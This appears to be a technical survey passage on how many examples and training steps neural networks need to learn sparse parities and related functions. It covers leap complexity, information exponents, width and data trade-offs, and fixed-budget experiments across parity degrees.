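The proof for ReLU networks required $d^{k+1}$ examples, while finding the support needs roughly $d^{k-1}$. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) closed this gap, up to logarithmic factors, by changing the activation and the update rule.

Their network has one hidden layer of about $5^k$ units with activation $z^k$. Its output weights are fixed at $\pm 1$. For $k = 2$ it is easy to see why this activation suits parity:

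$$(x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2 = 4x_1x_2 .$$

For general $k$, adding or subtracting the $k$-th powers of all $2^k$ signed sums of the relevant bits gives $2^k k!$ times the parity.

With the activation $z^k$, the population gradient on every irrelevant weight is exactly zero, because the derivative of $z^k$ is a polynomial of degree $k-1$ and can't correlate with a product of $k+1$ bits. On a relevant weight, the gradient's absolute value at the start is $k!$ whether $k$ is even or odd, so biases are unnecessary.

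The update rule, *sign SGD*, uses only the sign of each gradient entry and treats entries below a threshold of $0.1\,k!$ as zero. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For a learning rate $\eta$, a weight changes according to

$$w_j \leftarrow (1 - \eta)\, w_j + \eta\, s_j ,$$

where $s_j$ is $+1$, $-1$ or 0. On an irrelevant bit $s_j$ is 0, and the weight decays exponentially. What happens on the relevant bits depends on whether the unit's output weight matches the product of the signs of its relevant weights. If it does, $s_j$ equals $w_j$, and the weight stays exactly where it was. If it doesn't, all the unit's weights decay. The network thus learns the parity by keeping the useful starting weights and discarding the rest, in a number of steps proportional to $k \log d$.

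The sampling error must be small enough that no irrelevant entry crosses the threshold. At the start, a unit's weighted sum is typically of size $\sqrt d$, so the derivative on one example is of order $d^{(k-1)/2}$. Averaging over somewhat more than $d^{k-1}$ examples brings the sampling error well below $k!$. Training takes few steps, so the total number of examples is also of order $d^{k-1}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Kou and colleagues count one query per weight and example, which gives about $d^k$ queries for fixed $k$, in line with the SQ lower bound.

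The experiments were small. Average test accuracy over ten runs was 99.7 percent for $k = 2$ on 8 bits, 97.8 percent for $k = 3$ on 16 bits and 96.9 percent for $k = 4$ on 20 bits. The method also has an advantage over an ordinary network, because the designer sets the power in the activation equal to the degree of the hidden parity. The result shows that a gradient method can reach the rate, but it doesn't show that standard ReLU training does.

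### Trading data, width, time and luck

All these results assume fresh examples. When the data are limited, a network can make up for the shortage with other resources. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, begin with a version of the SQ bound that includes all of them. For a model with $r$ adjustable weights, trained for $T$ steps with gradients as precise as $m$ examples allow, the bound on the chance of making any progress towards the hardest parity is roughly

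$$\frac{2\, r\, T\, m}{\binom{d}{k}} ,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With 5,000 weights, 1,000 steps and 100 examples, the chance for a 10-bit parity on 50 bits is at most about 10 percent. Doubling any of the three resources doubles the limit. The bound assumes adversarial errors in the gradient, so ordinary training may do better.

To show that networks can trade width for data, Edelman and colleagues start each hidden unit with $s$ randomly chosen weights at 1 and all others at 0. If the chosen positions include the whole support, the unit computes a majority vote of $s$ bits instead of $d$, and its signal is of order $s^{-(k-1)/2}$.

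For $d = 99$, $k = 4$ and $s = 21$, about one unit in 630 covers all four relevant bits. Such a unit's signal on a relevant bit is about 11 times that of a unit with all 99 weights at 1, so it can detect the bit with about 125 times fewer examples. A wide network contains many of these units, which the researchers compare to winning lottery tickets.

Their main theorem, for even $k$ and $s$ above a threshold that depends on $k$ and the target error, requires the following:

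| starting weights | width | examples |
|---|---|---|
| general $s$ | $(d/s)^k$ | $(s/k)^{k-1} d^2 \log d$ |
| $s$ proportional to $d$ | independent of $d$ | $d^{k+1} \log d$ |
| $s$ fixed | $d^k$ | $d^2 \log d$ |

The table omits factors that depend only on $k$ and the target error. Moving along this frontier doesn't reduce the total work. Kou and colleagues put the lowest query count on the frontier at about $d^{k+2}$, the same as for the ReLU theorem of Barak and colleagues.

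When $s$ is smaller than $k$, a lucky unit starts with $s$ of the relevant positions and only has to find the other $k - s$. For even $s$ and $k$, Edelman and colleagues prove that width of order $(d/k)^s$ and about $(d/k)^{k-s-1}$ examples are enough for some part of the network to compute the parity approximately after one step. In this version the other weights start slightly above zero, because the gradient would otherwise vanish. They don't prove that further training isolates the useful part.

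About 200,000 training runs tested the trade-off. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 100,000 units, and each trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 100 to a million examples. Some runs began with ordinary weights and others with sparse ones. Wider networks could learn from smaller datasets, often far smaller than $d^k$. They also succeeded more often and needed fewer steps. Starting with two nonzero weights per unit worked best.

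With the smallest datasets that worked, the network generalized long after it had fitted its training examples, a delay known as *grokking*. More data usually helped, but in narrower networks, adding examples within a certain range of dataset sizes made training slower and less reliable. This effect disappeared in wider networks.

Barak and colleagues found that the benefit of width plateaus, but they used fresh batches. With unlimited data, even an average unit eventually gets a clear signal, so more units add little. With a small dataset, sampling error hides the signal from most units and only lucky ones can find the support, so width helps more.

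Sparse starting weights help only when the parity depends on few input bits. In experiments by Abbe and colleagues, they prevented networks from learning the full parity, but for a 3-bit parity, ignoring most of the input helps.

Edelman and colleagues also tried wide networks with sparse starting weights on 16 real tabular classification tasks, where a few columns often determine the answer. Width helped on almost all the tasks. Sparse starting weights helped on some, especially after the researchers cut the datasets to a small fraction of their size, and in some cases the networks beat carefully tuned random forests. The researchers describe these tests as preliminary.

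### Trading width for gradient precision

If many hidden units compute nearly the same function, counting them overstates what a network can detect. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) therefore uses *effective width*, the number of independent functions needed to approximate the outputs of all hidden units to a chosen accuracy. For example, a thousand copies of one unit have an effective width of 1.

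Singh and colleagues ask how large the effective width must be at the start of training if each gradient entry has an adversarial error of up to $\tau$. They assume that the learner leaves its hidden layer unchanged whenever every reported gradient is zero. Flipping the sign of a starting weight doesn't change the absolute size of any correlation with a parity, so they treat units that differ only in such signs as the same. For fixed $k$, the required effective width is then about

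$$d^{k-1} \tau^2 ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. For a 3-bit parity on 100 bits, ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 calls for an effective width of about 100, while an error of 0.01 calls for only a few units.

To show that this width is sufficient, Singh and colleagues use units that each read a pool of $s$ input bits through a shifted tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation. The shift acts as a bias, so the construction works for both odd and even $k$. A relevant bit can be detected if some pool contains the other $k-1$ relevant bits. A random pool contains them with probability about $(s/d)^{k-1}$, so about $(d/s)^{k-1} \log d$ units can cover every case. The signal is of order $s^{-(k-1)/2}$, and $\tau$ can be almost as large. Multiplying the width by $1/\tau^2$ therefore gives $d^{k-1}$ for any pool size, up to a logarithmic factor.

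This construction needs fewer resources than the frontier of Edelman and colleagues, partly because it solves an easier problem. It identifies the support from one round of gradients, using a decoding rule designed for parity, but doesn't train a network to compute the label. The matching lower bound depends on ignoring the signs of the weights. If units with different signs count separately, the proven minimum drops to $d^{k-2}\tau^2$, and nobody knows whether a trainable network could exploit the difference.

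Averaging over $N$ fresh examples gives an error of about $1/\sqrt N$, which suggests that effective width times the number of examples must be at least about $d^{k-1}$. Singh and colleagues present this as a prediction rather than a theorem, because it treats the hidden layer as nearly fixed while the evidence accumulates.

The prediction was tested on 3-bit parities with $d$ = 5, 7, 9 and 11 input bits by adding up the estimated effective width over all steps until the network succeeded. Dividing this total by $d^2$ made the results for different input lengths roughly agree. However, the range of input lengths is so narrow that growth as $d^2$ and growth as $d^3$ differ by a factor of only 2.2 across it. The method also gives an upper bound on effective width that may be loose.

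In another test with 10 bits, larger effective widths let the network fit its training data in fewer steps, as predicted. Accuracy on new inputs also improved sooner as the effective width increased, but only up to a certain width. Beyond that, the improvement took longer again. Singh and colleagues suggest that a very wide network can fit the examples by adjusting only its output weights, which removes the error signal that the hidden layer needs to find the support.

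## Why degree alone does not measure difficulty

Gradient descent needs about $d^{k-1}$ examples to learn a $k$-bit parity because it has to pick out all $k$ bits from one faint correlation. Other functions of the same degree can be far cheaper. Compare

$$f(x) = x_1x_2x_3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Both functions depend on three bits and have degree 3. The degree of a general function is the size of the largest set with a nonzero Fourier coefficient. Since $g$ takes the values $\pm 1$ and $\pm 3$, the network has to predict a number and is trained with the squared loss.

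### How one learned bit exposes the next

Consider a hidden unit with a smooth activation $\phi$ in a network whose output starts near zero. Gradient descent then changes weight $w_i$ in proportion to the average of the target times $x_i\,\phi'(w \cdot x)$. For $f$ and $i = 3$, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_x[x_1x_2\,\phi'(w \cdot x)] \approx c\, w_1 w_2$$

when the weights are small, with a constant $c$ that depends on the activation. Starting weights are typically about $1/\sqrt d$, so the signal is about $1/d$, and the same holds for the other two relevant weights.

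For $g$, the term $x_1$ gives $w_1$ a signal that doesn't shrink with $d$. Once $w_1$ has grown, the term $x_1x_2$ gives $w_2$ a signal proportional to $w_1$. The term $x_1x_2x_3$ then gives $w_3$ a signal proportional to $w_1w_2$, which is no longer small.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, turn this idea into a definition. A function has the *merged-staircase property* if some ordering $S_1, \dots, S_r$ of the sets with nonzero Fourier coefficients satisfies

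$$\big|S_i \setminus (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{i-1})\big| \le 1 \quad \text{for every } i .$$

Each product may therefore bring in at most one new bit. The function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4$ has the property, but $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ does not, because $x_3x_4$ brings in two new bits.

For a fixed number of relevant bits, they prove that a two-layer network can learn a function from a number of fresh examples proportional to $d$ only if the function has the property. The proof replaces training with its limit for large $d$, in which the weights on the relevant bits start at exactly zero. For $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$, symmetry keeps $w_2$ and $w_3$ equal, and their common value changes at a rate proportional to itself. Since it starts at zero, it stays there, and the network never learns the product. In actual training, the weights start at about $1/\sqrt d$, so this value can grow exponentially,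 and the network should need only about $\log d$ times as many examples.

The property is also nearly sufficient. One exception is $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$, which stays the same if we swap bits 1 and 2 and also swap bits 3 and 4. In the limit, every unit gives bits 1 and 2 the same weight, so the network's coefficients on $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$ must be equal, while the target's are 1 and 0. Such exceptions require exact coincidences among the coefficients, which random coefficients avoid with probability 1. The general proof uses an impractical polynomial activation of degree $2^{8p}$ for $p$ relevant bits, but the proof for plain staircases like $g$ needs only a suitable smooth activation.

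### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend the definition to larger steps. The *leap complexity*, or leap, of a function is the largest number of new bits that any product brings in, under the best possible ordering:

$$\mathrm{Leap} = \min_{\text{orderings}} \; \max_i \; \big|S_i \setminus (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{i-1})\big| .$$

Functions with the merged-staircase property have leap 1. The three products in $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7$ add one, two and four new bits in turn, so the function has leap 4, the largest of these numbers. An isolated parity has a leap equal to its degree.

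Their conjecture is that a fully connected network trained by SGD on fresh examples, one per step, needs about

$$d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap} - 1,\; 1)}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors. It assumes the squared loss, a fixed number of relevant bits and starting weights with no preferred direction, and it allows for rare exceptions like the one above. The next table applies the formula to five targets of degree 10 on 100 bits.

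| target | leap | examples |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + \dots + x_1 \cdots x_{10}$ | 1 | $10^2$ |
| $x_1x_2 + x_1 \cdots x_4 + \dots + x_1 \cdots x_{10}$ | 2 | $10^2$ |
| $x_1 \cdots x_5 + x_1 \cdots x_{10}$ | 5 | $10^8$ |
| $x_1 + x_1 \cdots x_{10}$ | 9 | $10^{16}$ |
| $x_1 \cdots x_{10}$ | 10 | $10^{18}$ |

A method that only reweights fixed features needs on the order of $d^{10} = 10^{20}$ examples for all five, so for such methods the degree does measure difficulty.

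The table sets every constant to 1, which makes its estimate far too high for the isolated parity and far too low, at 100 examples, for the staircase. For the isolated parity, the calculation for a unit that starts as a majority vote gives about $2 \times 10^{14}$ examples on 101 bits, which is still two million times as many as 100,000 steps with batches of 1,000 would use. For the staircase, the 2022 proof gives a bound that grows as $e^{e^p}$, where $p$ is the number of relevant bits, and at $p = 10$ this factor has more than 9,500 digits. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that two-layer networks need a factor exponential in $p$, and that only deeper networks can avoid it.

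### What is proved about the leap

For an isolated parity on bits, Kou and colleagues achieve the $d^{k-1}$ rate with sign SGD. The 2023 theorem covers sums of products with larger leaps, but it assumes Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network with smooth activations, and nested products such as $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$, where each product contains the previous one and adds at least two coordinates. Training updates the hidden layer before the output layer, with an extra step to keep the weights from growing too large. Under these conditions, the hidden layer finds all the relevant coordinates in about $d^{\mathrm{Leap} - 1}$ steps.

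The matching lower bound applies to learners restricted to *correlational statistical queries*, which return only the average of the label times some function of the input. Abbe and colleagues prove that on random bits, such learners have complexity of at least order $d^{\mathrm{Leap}}$. This agrees with the conjecture, because each SGD step computes about $d$ gradient entries per unit. Like other query bounds, this one assumes noise that differs from the noise in ordinary SGD. Barzilai and Shamir remove that assumption for some targets on Gaussian inputs, but the general conjecture for bits remains open.

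The staircase is easy to learn only because the learner can use each answer to choose its next query. In *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) compare learners that adapt their queries with learners that fix them all in advance. For a four-step staircase, the complexity of learning with correlational queries is about $d$ with adaptation and $d^4$ without it. They liken the non-adaptive learner to a network that takes a single gradient step.

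### Networks that learn in steps

In the 2022 simulations, a network with 100 hidden units learned a four-step staircase function on 100 bits. It learned the four products in order of degree, and its error closely matched the prediction of the limiting equation.

A more demanding test in the 2023 paper used the target

$$x_1 + x_1 \cdots x_5 + x_1 \cdots x_9 + x_1 \cdots x_{14}$$

on 100 bits, with 300 hidden units and both layers training at once. The products bring in 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. The network learned $x_1$ in roughly $d$ steps, the next two products in about $d^3$ steps each, and the product of 14 bits in about $d^4$, or $10^8$, steps. By the same formula, an isolated parity of 14 bits would need $10^{26}$. With a constant learning rate, the proof guarantees the $d^{\mathrm{Leap}-1}$ rate only for the largest leap, but this network seemed to reach it at every stage. Abbe and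 colleagues don't have an explanation.

The same pattern of plateaus and sudden drops appeared in deeper networks. A five-layer residual network, in which shortcut connections carry signals past some layers, learned $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1 \cdots x_6$ on 50, 100, 200 and 400 bits. The plateaus became more pronounced as the number of bits grew. By contrast, a two-layer network on 50 bits found the support of the leap-1 function $g$ in under 5,000 steps, without a plateau.

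Fitting the target can still be hard after the network has found the support. With Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network quickly found the three relevant coordinates of $g$ but then struggled to fit the products, and a five-layer network did better. The problem could be much worse with many relevant bits. The function $x_1 + \dots + x_p + x_1 \cdots x_p$ has leap 1 for any $p$, since every bit correlates with the target on its own. After finding all $p$ bits, the network still has to compute their parity, much as it would for a full parity.

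*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) deals with this case using *hierarchical staircase functions*, a generalisation for deeper networks. The leap counts only new bits, while their definition includes how many earlier products a new one combines.

### Information and generative exponents

Hermite polynomials are the counterpart, for Gaussian inputs, of parities for bits. The first three are $\mathrm{He}_1(z) = z$, $\mathrm{He}_2(z) = z^2 - 1$ and $\mathrm{He}_3(z) = z^3 - 3z$, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. Suppose the label is $y = h(z)$, where $z = u \cdot x$ is the input's projection onto an unknown direction $u$ of length 1. The information exponent is the lowest positive degree that appears in the Hermite expansion of $h$.

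The polynomials $z^3$ and $\mathrm{He}_3(z)$ both have degree 3, but they differ in information exponent, which is the lowest degree of any nonconstant term in a function's Hermite expansion. The information exponent is 3 for $\mathrm{He}_3(z)$ but 1 for $z^3$, which equals $\mathrm{He}_3(z) + 3\,\mathrm{He}_1(z)$. In an experiment by Abbe and colleagues with 500 inputs, a network got stuck on a plateau with $\mathrm{He}_3$ but not with $\mathrm{He}_1 + \mathrm{He}_3$. When the information exponent $q$ is at least 2, SGD on fresh examples needs about $d^{q-1}$ of them, where $d$ is the input dimension.

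The information exponent describes only the signal at the start of training, whereas the leap covers every later stage. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), for example, a single ReLU unit has information exponent 1, but the sum of two has leap 2. Training first finds the direction midway between the two units' weight vectors, which has a linear signal. It later finds the direction that separates them, which has a weaker, quadratic signal.

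A learner can sometimes lower the exponent by transforming the labels. If $y = \mathrm{He}_3(z)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\mathrm{He}_1(z)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y^2\,\mathrm{He}_2(z)] = 36, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y^3\,\mathrm{He}_1(z)] = 324 .$$

Squaring the labels reveals a signal of degree 2, and cubing them reveals one of degree 1. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024), Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues define the *generative exponent* $s$ as the lowest degree that any function of the label can reveal. They prove that efficient SQ algorithms need at least about $d^{s/2}$ examples when $s > 2$, although on the order of $d$ examples are enough to identify the direction.

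Polynomials have a generative exponent of at most 2, but $z^2e^{-z^2}$ has an exponent of 4, and Damian and colleagues construct smooth targets with arbitrarily large exponents. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove that a gradient-based method for two-layer networks achieves the $d^{s/2}$ rate. In their experiments with $z^2e^{-z^2}$, the number of examples needed grew roughly as $d^2$, as predicted. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the theory to several hidden directions. However, a low exponent doesn't guarantee easy learning. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds large gaps in seemingly easy cases when the labels are very noisy.

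### Changing the loss or reusing examples

Under the squared loss, the label enters the gradient only as a multiplier, so training can detect only correlations with the label itself. Other losses transform the label. Joshi and colleagues use the target

$$y = x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_4 + x_1x_3x_4 + x_2x_3x_4 ,$$

which has leap 3 and costs about $d^3$ queries with the squared loss. With the absolute loss $|y - f|$, it costs only about $d$.

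The following table shows why. It groups the 16 settings of the four bits by how many of them equal $-1$.

| bits equal to $-1$ | settings | $y$ | sign of $y$ | average of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | $+$ | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | $-2$ | $-$ | $\frac12$ |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | $+$ | $-\frac12$ |
| 4 | 1 | $-4$ | $-$ | $-1$ |

The average of $y\,x_1$ over all settings is zero, but replacing $y$ with its sign makes the average $-\frac18$. When the network's output is near zero, the gradient of the absolute loss depends on the label only through that sign, so the gradient contains a signal for every relevant bit from the start.

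Reusing examples has a similar effect even with the squared loss. A gradient step on an example adds a multiple of $y\,x$ to a unit's weights. If the next step uses the same example, the unit's derivative depends on $y$, so the new gradient contains $y$ multiplied by a function of $y$. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that, for many targets, using each batch twice overcomes the limits set by the information exponent and the leap, though some symmetric functions remain hard. According to *Repetita Iuvant* (2024), ordinary training with several passes over the data benefits in the same way. For polynomials in a fixed number of hidden directions, *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) notes that transforming the labels can reduce the number of examples needed to about $d$.

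None of this helps identify the bits of an isolated parity. Its label has only two values, so any function of the label is a constant plus a multiple of the label. For example, squaring the label gives 1, and cubing it gives the label back. Joshi and colleagues accordingly prove that for two-valued labels, general statistical queries have the same exponent as correlational ones. A 10-bit parity has leap 10 under any loss.

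Training repeatedly on a fixed set of examples might still reduce the amount of data needed. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that it takes about $d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap}/2,\,1)}$ examples, which for the 10-bit parity on 100 bits would be $10^{10}$ instead of $10^{18}$. The conjecture does not cover computation, though. In the SQ bound, fewer examples mean a coarser tolerance and therefore more queries, so the bound gives no reason to expect total computation to fall.

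### Globality

The leap and the exponents assume that the inputs are independent bits or Gaussians. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a measure, the *globality degree*, for any distribution of input tokens (the symbols a transformer reads). It is the smallest number of input positions that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the whole input, carry non-negligible information about the label, meaning at least some fixed power of $1/n$ for inputs of length $n$. They conjecture that a standard transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if the globality degree stays bounded as inputs get longer.

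In the main test used by Abbe and colleagues, a transformer must decide whether two points in a graph are connected. The graph is either one cycle of $2n$ edges or two separate cycles of $n$ edges each, and the input lists the edges in scrambled form. Any $n - 1$ edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$. The training time of transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters rose steeply with $n$. For $n$ of 7 or more, the smallest failed to learn the task in 100,000 iterations, each with 512 fresh examples. For a variant with three cycles, they prove that noisy gradient descent on a transformer of polynomial size cannot efficiently do better than chance.

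Dense parities have unbounded globality too, because the number of ones and any fixed set of bits together carry too little information about the label. The number of ones determines the full parity, however, so the conjecture implies that a standard transformer can beat chance on it. The version suggested for fully connected networks leaves out the token counts, which raises the globality of the full parity to $d$. But this version can't account for the networks that learn the full parity from starting weights of $\pm 1$.

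Globality also measures only whether a network can start learning. The target $x_1 + x_1 \cdots x_{10}$ has globality 1 because $x_1$ alone is informative, but it has leap 9, and learning the product takes almost all the training time.

### Applying a parity limit to other rules

A high-degree rule is hard for gradient descent when its lower-degree terms give no information about which bits it depends on. A network's failure to learn 10-bit parities within some budget is evidence about rules with a leap of 10, but not about all rules of degree 10. A majority vote of 51 bits has degree 51 but leap 1, because each bit correlates with the result.

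The leap has its own blind spot, because it depends only on which coefficients are nonzero and not on how large they are. Consider

$$x_1x_2x_3 + 0.001\,(x_1 + x_1x_2) ,$$

which also has leap 1. Detecting a correlation of 0.001 takes around a million examples, while an isolated 3-bit parity on 100 bits takes around $d^2 = 10{,}000$. At that input length the small terms are useless, and the function is as hard as the parity alone. They would start to help only at around 1,000 bits.

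A network can also reach accuracy well above chance without ever learning a parity that the rule contains. Suppose the label equals $x_1$ when $x_2 = +1$ and the parity of ten other bits when $x_2 = -1$. A network can quickly learn the first case, which covers half the inputs, and this brings its accuracy to 75 percent. The rest of the rule has a leap of 10, so on 100 bits the accuracy would stay at 75 percent for any realistic training budget.

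## Experiments that raise the degree under a fixed budget

When experimenters raise the degree of a parity and keep the training budget fixed, accuracy stays near 100 percent at first and then drops to chance within a few degrees. The same drop would occur if the amount of training required rose smoothly with the degree, so the drop does not by itself show a hard limit on what the network can learn.

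### How a smooth cost gives a sharp frontier

Suppose that learning a parity of degree $k$ takes $c\,d^{k-1}$ steps. The $d^{k-1}$ rate of Kou and colleagues counts examples, but with a fixed batch size the number of steps is proportional to it, and $c$ absorbs the difference. A budget of $T$ steps then reaches the degree

$$k_{\max} = 1 + \frac{\log(T/c)}{\log d} ,$$

rounded down.

For example, with $d = 50$, $c = 1$ and $T = 100{,}000$, the formula gives 3.94, so the frontier is degree 3. Degree 3 needs 2,500 steps, a fortieth of the budget. Degree 4 needs 125,000, which is 25% over the budget, and degree 5 needs 6.25 million. Each further degree needs 50 times as many steps, so a fiftyfold increase in the budget, or a fiftyfold reduction in $c$ through better tuning, gains exactly one degree. The value $c = 1$ is arbitrary, and these numbers don't predict where any real network fails.

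The frontier looks even sharper because learning curves typically have a long plateau. A run at degree 4 would stop after 80 percent of the steps it needs, probably with accuracy still close to 50 percent. A run at degree 10 would probably end with similar accuracy, even though it needs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ steps.

The formula assumes that the rest of the task, including $d$, stays the same as $k$ rises. Two experiments from October 2026 test a range of degrees, but their inputs change along with the degree, which makes it harder to tell what caused the failure.

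### Products of up to 20 noisy signs

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained a small network on parities of every degree from 1 to 20. It had 32 inputs, one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units and two outputs, one for each label. The inputs were noisy real numbers instead of bits. For degree $k$, Zhang and Liu split the 32 input coordinates into $k$ blocks of nearly equal size and hid a random sign $s_j$ in each block:

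$$x_j = \frac{4}{\sqrt k}\, s_j u_j + \text{noise}, \qquad y = \prod_{j=1}^{k} s_j .$$

Here $u_j$ is a fixed unit vector within block $j$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35 in each coordinate. The task is a full parity of $k$ hidden signs, one from each block. The network has to learn the directions as well as the product of the signs.

The experiment compared three optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Momentum SGD carries part of each step over into the next. Adam rescales the step for each weight by the typical size of its recent gradients. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the size of the update across directions. Each run lasted 200 passes over 8,192 training examples, with three random seeds per setting. For every degree and optimiser, Zhang and Liu tried between four and seven learning rates and kept the one that gave the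 best accuracy on separate validation data.

The next table shows the average test accuracy in percent. The "best possible" column gives the accuracy of an ideal predictor that knows all the directions and errs only when the noise hides a sign. The last column is the number of training examples, 8,192, divided by the number of possible sign patterns, $2^k$.

| degree | momentum SGD | Adam | Muon | best possible | examples per pattern |
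|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 32 |
| 9 | 92.0 | 89.5 | 84.6 | 99.9 | 16 |
| 10 | 84.8 | 78.1 | 75.0 | 99.8 | 8 |
| 11 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 52.3 | 99.7 | 4 |
| 12 | 52.9 | 51.9 | 49.9 | 99.5 | 2 |
| 13 | 49.9 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 99.1 | 1 |
| 20 | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.6 | 90.5 | 0.008 |

From degree 13 on, every average was within 0.6 percentage points of chance. The fall from 98 percent to chance takes about four degrees, which is slower than expected from the formula. The three seeds agreed to within a few points, so the gradual fall isn't an artefact of averaging successful and failed runs. At degree 10, for example, individual networks trained with momentum SGD ended up at around 85 percent. One likely reason for the gentler slope is that each extra degree only doubles the number of sign patterns here, whereas in the illustration it multiplies the training required by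 50.

The high values in the "best possible" column show that the inputs still contain the answer at degree 20, but not that a network with 64 hidden units could extract it. Shoshani and Shamir's zigzag construction would need only about $k$ units, but it relies on a sum of signs whose noise has a standard deviation of $0.35k/4$, and sums with opposite labels are only 2 apart. A rough calculation gives the zigzag an accuracy of 75 percent at degree 10, 63 percent at degree 13 and 51 percent at degree 20. Momentum SGD beat this at degree 10, so it found a better solution, probably one that reduces the noise in the signs before combining them. Nobody has shown that 64 units are enough to do this for 20 signs, so limited capacity, as well as training, could explain the failure at the highest degrees.

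The signal also gets weaker as the degree rises. Zhang and Liu kept the total length of the noiseless input at 4, so the amplitude of each sign falls from 4 at degree 1 to 1.26 at degree 10 and 0.89 at degree 20, while the noise stays the same. The blocks also shrink, from 32 coordinates to one or two. A drop in accuracy between two degrees therefore reflects several changes.

High accuracy at low degrees could also come from memorisation. At degree 8, the training set contains each sign pattern about 32 times, so a network could classify fresh noisy examples correctly by memorising the label of each pattern. But memorisation would have worked well beyond the degree at which the networks failed, so at those higher degrees they learned neither the parity rule nor a lookup table. About 98 percent of patterns appear in the training set at degree 11 and 63 percent at degree 13. With signs decoded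 as accurately as the noise allows, a lookup table would reach about 99 percent accuracy at degree 11 and 81 percent at degree 13.

In Zhang and Liu's experiments at degree 11, networks trained with all three optimisers reached about 79 percent training accuracy, but their test accuracy ranged from 52 to 63 percent. Each network had fitted part of its training set in a way that generalised only partly, or hardly at all, to new examples. This suggests that slow optimisation was not the only problem.

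The ranking of the optimisers is less certain than the overall shape of the results. Widening the search for momentum SGD at degree 10 raised its validation accuracy from 81.5 to 85.4 percent. Muon did best at the lowest learning rate in its range at every degree from 7 to 12, so a lower rate might have improved it. At degree 11, the best momentum SGD networks came from the last 20 passes, so more training might have produced better ones.

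### Freezing the weights on irrelevant inputs

The parity scan had no extra irrelevant inputs. In a separate task, Zhang and Liu tested whether such inputs can stop a network from learning a product of several signs. The network had 256 hidden units and 3,124 inputs, of which 80 carried information about the label, 320 encoded unrelated products, and 2,724 were noise. On half of the examples, which Zhang and Liu call the fourth stage, the label was a product of four hidden signs, and the lower-order parts of the rule didn't help predict it.

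After normal training on 8,192 examples, the network classified about 50 percent of those training examples correctly with each of the three optimisers. Seventeen other optimiser configurations did no better. Zhang and Liu then froze the first-layer weights on all 3,044 irrelevant inputs at their random starting values. Those inputs still reached the hidden units, but the network could no longer adapt to them.

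| treatment of irrelevant inputs | momentum SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal training | 50.2 | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| set to zero at test time only | 50.1 | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| weights frozen during training | 70.6 | 68.5 | 69.0 |
| set to zero in training and testing | 83.1 | 79.7 | 72.8 |

Removing the irrelevant inputs after training didn't help, so the damage happens during training. A plausible explanation is that a sample of 8,192 examples contains many chance correlations between the label and 3,044 irrelevant inputs, and the network spends its training fitting them. Freezing the weights prevents this fitting.

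Freezing also removes 779,264 of the network's 800,514 adjustable weights, and having fewer weights might help by itself. But accuracy stayed at about 50 percent when only the weights on the pure-noise inputs were frozen, which is evidence against this explanation because that removes 87 percent of all adjustable weights. Zhang and Liu didn't run a control that froze the same number of weights elsewhere, or check that the improved networks use all four signs.

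The remedy doesn't always work. In another task, with weaker signals and fewer examples of the four-sign product, removing every irrelevant input left accuracy on those examples between 50.7 and 52.4 percent. The remedy also can't explain the frontier in the parity scan, because that scan had nothing of this kind to freeze.

### Parities of half the bits

Noiseless bits avoid the problem of a weakening signal. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used noiseless parities of a random half of the input bits, so $k = d/2$ for even $d$. Raising $d$ by 2 adds one relevant and one irrelevant bit, and roughly quadruples the number of candidate supports. The frontier formula for fixed $d$ doesn't apply, but if the training required were proportional to the number of candidates, ten times the budget would extend the frontier by about three input bits.

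The experiment compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plain layered network used in most earlier experiments, with a small transformer that reads the bits as a sequence of tokens. Each network trained for up to 10,000 steps with batches of 256, stopping early if it fitted 99.99 percent of the training data. Results are averages over at least five seeds.

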